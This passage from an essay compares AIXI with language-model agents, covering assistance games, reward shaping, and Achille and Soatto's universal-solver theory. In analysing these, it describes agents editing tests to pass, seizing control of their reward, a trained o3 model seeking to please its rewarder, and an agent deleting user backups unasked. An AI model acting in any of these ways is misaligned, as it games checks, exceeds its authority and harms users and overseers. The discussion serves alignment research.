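Whether language models are the best approximation of AIXI depends on the test. The standard measure, the Legg-Hutter score, is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Many simple environments produce strings of symbols that look nothing like human text. The 26 language models that Zenil and colleagues tested did worse than a simple counter on digits generated by small programs. If the biased game arrived as unlabelled bits, a language model would lose much of its initial advantage. No one can compute the score exactly, so the claim that language models are the best approximation is a judgement. It is very plausible for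 tasks people care about, but much less certain for the average over all computable environments.

Members of AIXI Labs expect agents that pursue long tasks and keep learning from rewards to become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they say the argument needs more rigour. Such agents would receive rewards during use, which would remove one of the largest differences in the table.

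Under this view, the warning about reward applies mainly to future agents. The organisation also hopes to adapt Cohen's cautious designs to language models. That requires obtaining the predictions and values those designs compare, but a policy provides only the probability of each action. It does not propose training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, advise against it.

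### Reward as a message

Critics object that AIXI solves the wrong problem because it maximises reward, whereas developers use reward to communicate what they want. The difference hardly matters in rock-paper-scissors, where the goal is to score well. It matters for the faulty calendar program, because the user wants to see appointments on the right day and the tests are only a proxy for that.

Some of these critics prefer to model the problem as an assistance game. The agent tries to help a person whose wishes it doesn't know, and it treats the person's words, actions and rewards as evidence about those wishes. It would gain nothing by editing the tests so that they passed, because the new result wouldn't be evidence of what the person wants. AIXI would value a reward obtained that way as much as any other.

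Current practice partly supports the objection. Developers usually reward agents for separate episodes, whose results they can judge more easily than months of continuous work. Short episodes also leave an agent little time to benefit from taking control of its reward, as in the example with five cycles left.

But the objection is about what developers intend, and training can produce something else. Højmark and colleagues studied an o3 run that included no safety training. Their results suggest that people can intend a reward as a message and still get a model that tries to please whoever gives the reward.

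If an agent really played an assistance game, the warning about taking over reward would not apply in its original form. The warning about priors would still matter a great deal, because the agent has to interpret what people say and do. An agent that starts out certain that users never need old backups may delete them without asking and take the users' silence as agreement, when they just haven't noticed the loss. More data of this kind would not correct the mistake.

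### What reward leaves behind

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, also objects that reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal. If reading error messages helped a coding model succeed in training, the model may keep reading them when nobody is scoring its work. AIXI would keep reading them only while it expected that to bring reward.

The table's entries on learning and reward fit this objection because nothing in the software requires a trained model to seek more reward. A model could still learn to do so, and the evidence from o3 and Olmo 3 is mixed.

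Members of AIXI Labs reply that training rewards success in a very wide range of tasks, and that a model that generalises well from this might come to pursue reward itself. They are unsure how far this goes. Learning during long tasks would strengthen their argument, because the model would receive rewards while it works.

If Turner is right about a particular model, one can't infer from AIXI that the model will try to control its reward. But the model could still be unsafe, because it may have learned some other goal that agreed with the reward in training and leads to harm elsewhere. AIXI is a poor guide to that problem because its definition fixes the goal from the start. A developer would have to examine what the model learned rather than rely on a proof about reward maximisation.

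### Learning in order to save time

Achille and Soatto (2025) start from a different ideal in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. They consider tasks in which a program can check any proposed answer, such as finding a proof that a proof checker accepts. Given unlimited time, an agent could solve every solvable task of this kind without learning, by trying all possible answers, so the benefit of learning is that the agent solves them faster.

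Their starting point is a result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff. A universal solver $U$ can handle any such task almost as well as the best specialised program $A$, apart from a constant factor:

$$T_U(x)\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A(x),$$

where $T_U(x)$ and $T_A(x)$ are the times the two need for problem $x$, and $\ell(A)$ is the length of $A$ in bits. If $A$ is 40 bits long and takes a millisecond, the bound for the universal solver is about 35 years. But earlier experience can make useful programs shorter to describe, for instance because they reuse known parts. If training shortens the description of $A$ to 10 bits, the bound falls to about one second.

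Achille and Soatto prove that the largest possible speed-up is

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})=I(h:D),$$

where $I(h:D)$ is the number of bits of information that the training data $D$ and the solution $h$ have in common. Human text and code share a great deal with the tasks people set. This gives a good account of why a language model can start the game with useful ideas, while MC-AIXI-CTW begins with none.

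The theory also implies that Achille and Soatto's solver would learn nothing from data generated by the universal prior, because the solver already has that prior. This is compatible with the results of Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained networks on the outputs of random programs, because an untrained network must first learn the prior.

On planning, Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model alone is not an optimal solver and needs a suitable search procedure around it. Suppose a model solves a problem in ten minutes in 90% of its attempts and gets stuck forever in the rest. If the scaffolding around the model waits for every attempt to finish, the expected time is infinite. If it stops each attempt after ten minutes and starts again, the expected time is $10/0.9$, or about 11 minutes.

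This ideal is almost the reverse of AIXI's. AIXI has unlimited computing time but must learn about an unknown environment, while Achille and Soatto's solver has limited time but can check its answers with certainty. Their theory therefore suits the calendar program better than rock-paper-scissors. An agent can test a change to the program before delivering it, but a player can't check a move before playing it and loses a point for each lost round. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that they leave out tasks in which the agent must also learn what counts as success.

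Under this view, there is no direct argument that an agent would protect its reward over a long future, since it can stop once the checker accepts an answer. A narrower concern about faulty checkers does carry over from AIXI. Suppose one candidate in a billion solves a problem, while one in a million passes the checker without solving it. A blind search would then find a false solution first about 99.9% of the time. Extra computing power would speed up the search without improving those odds, so the developer would have to fix the checker or steer the search towards real solutions.
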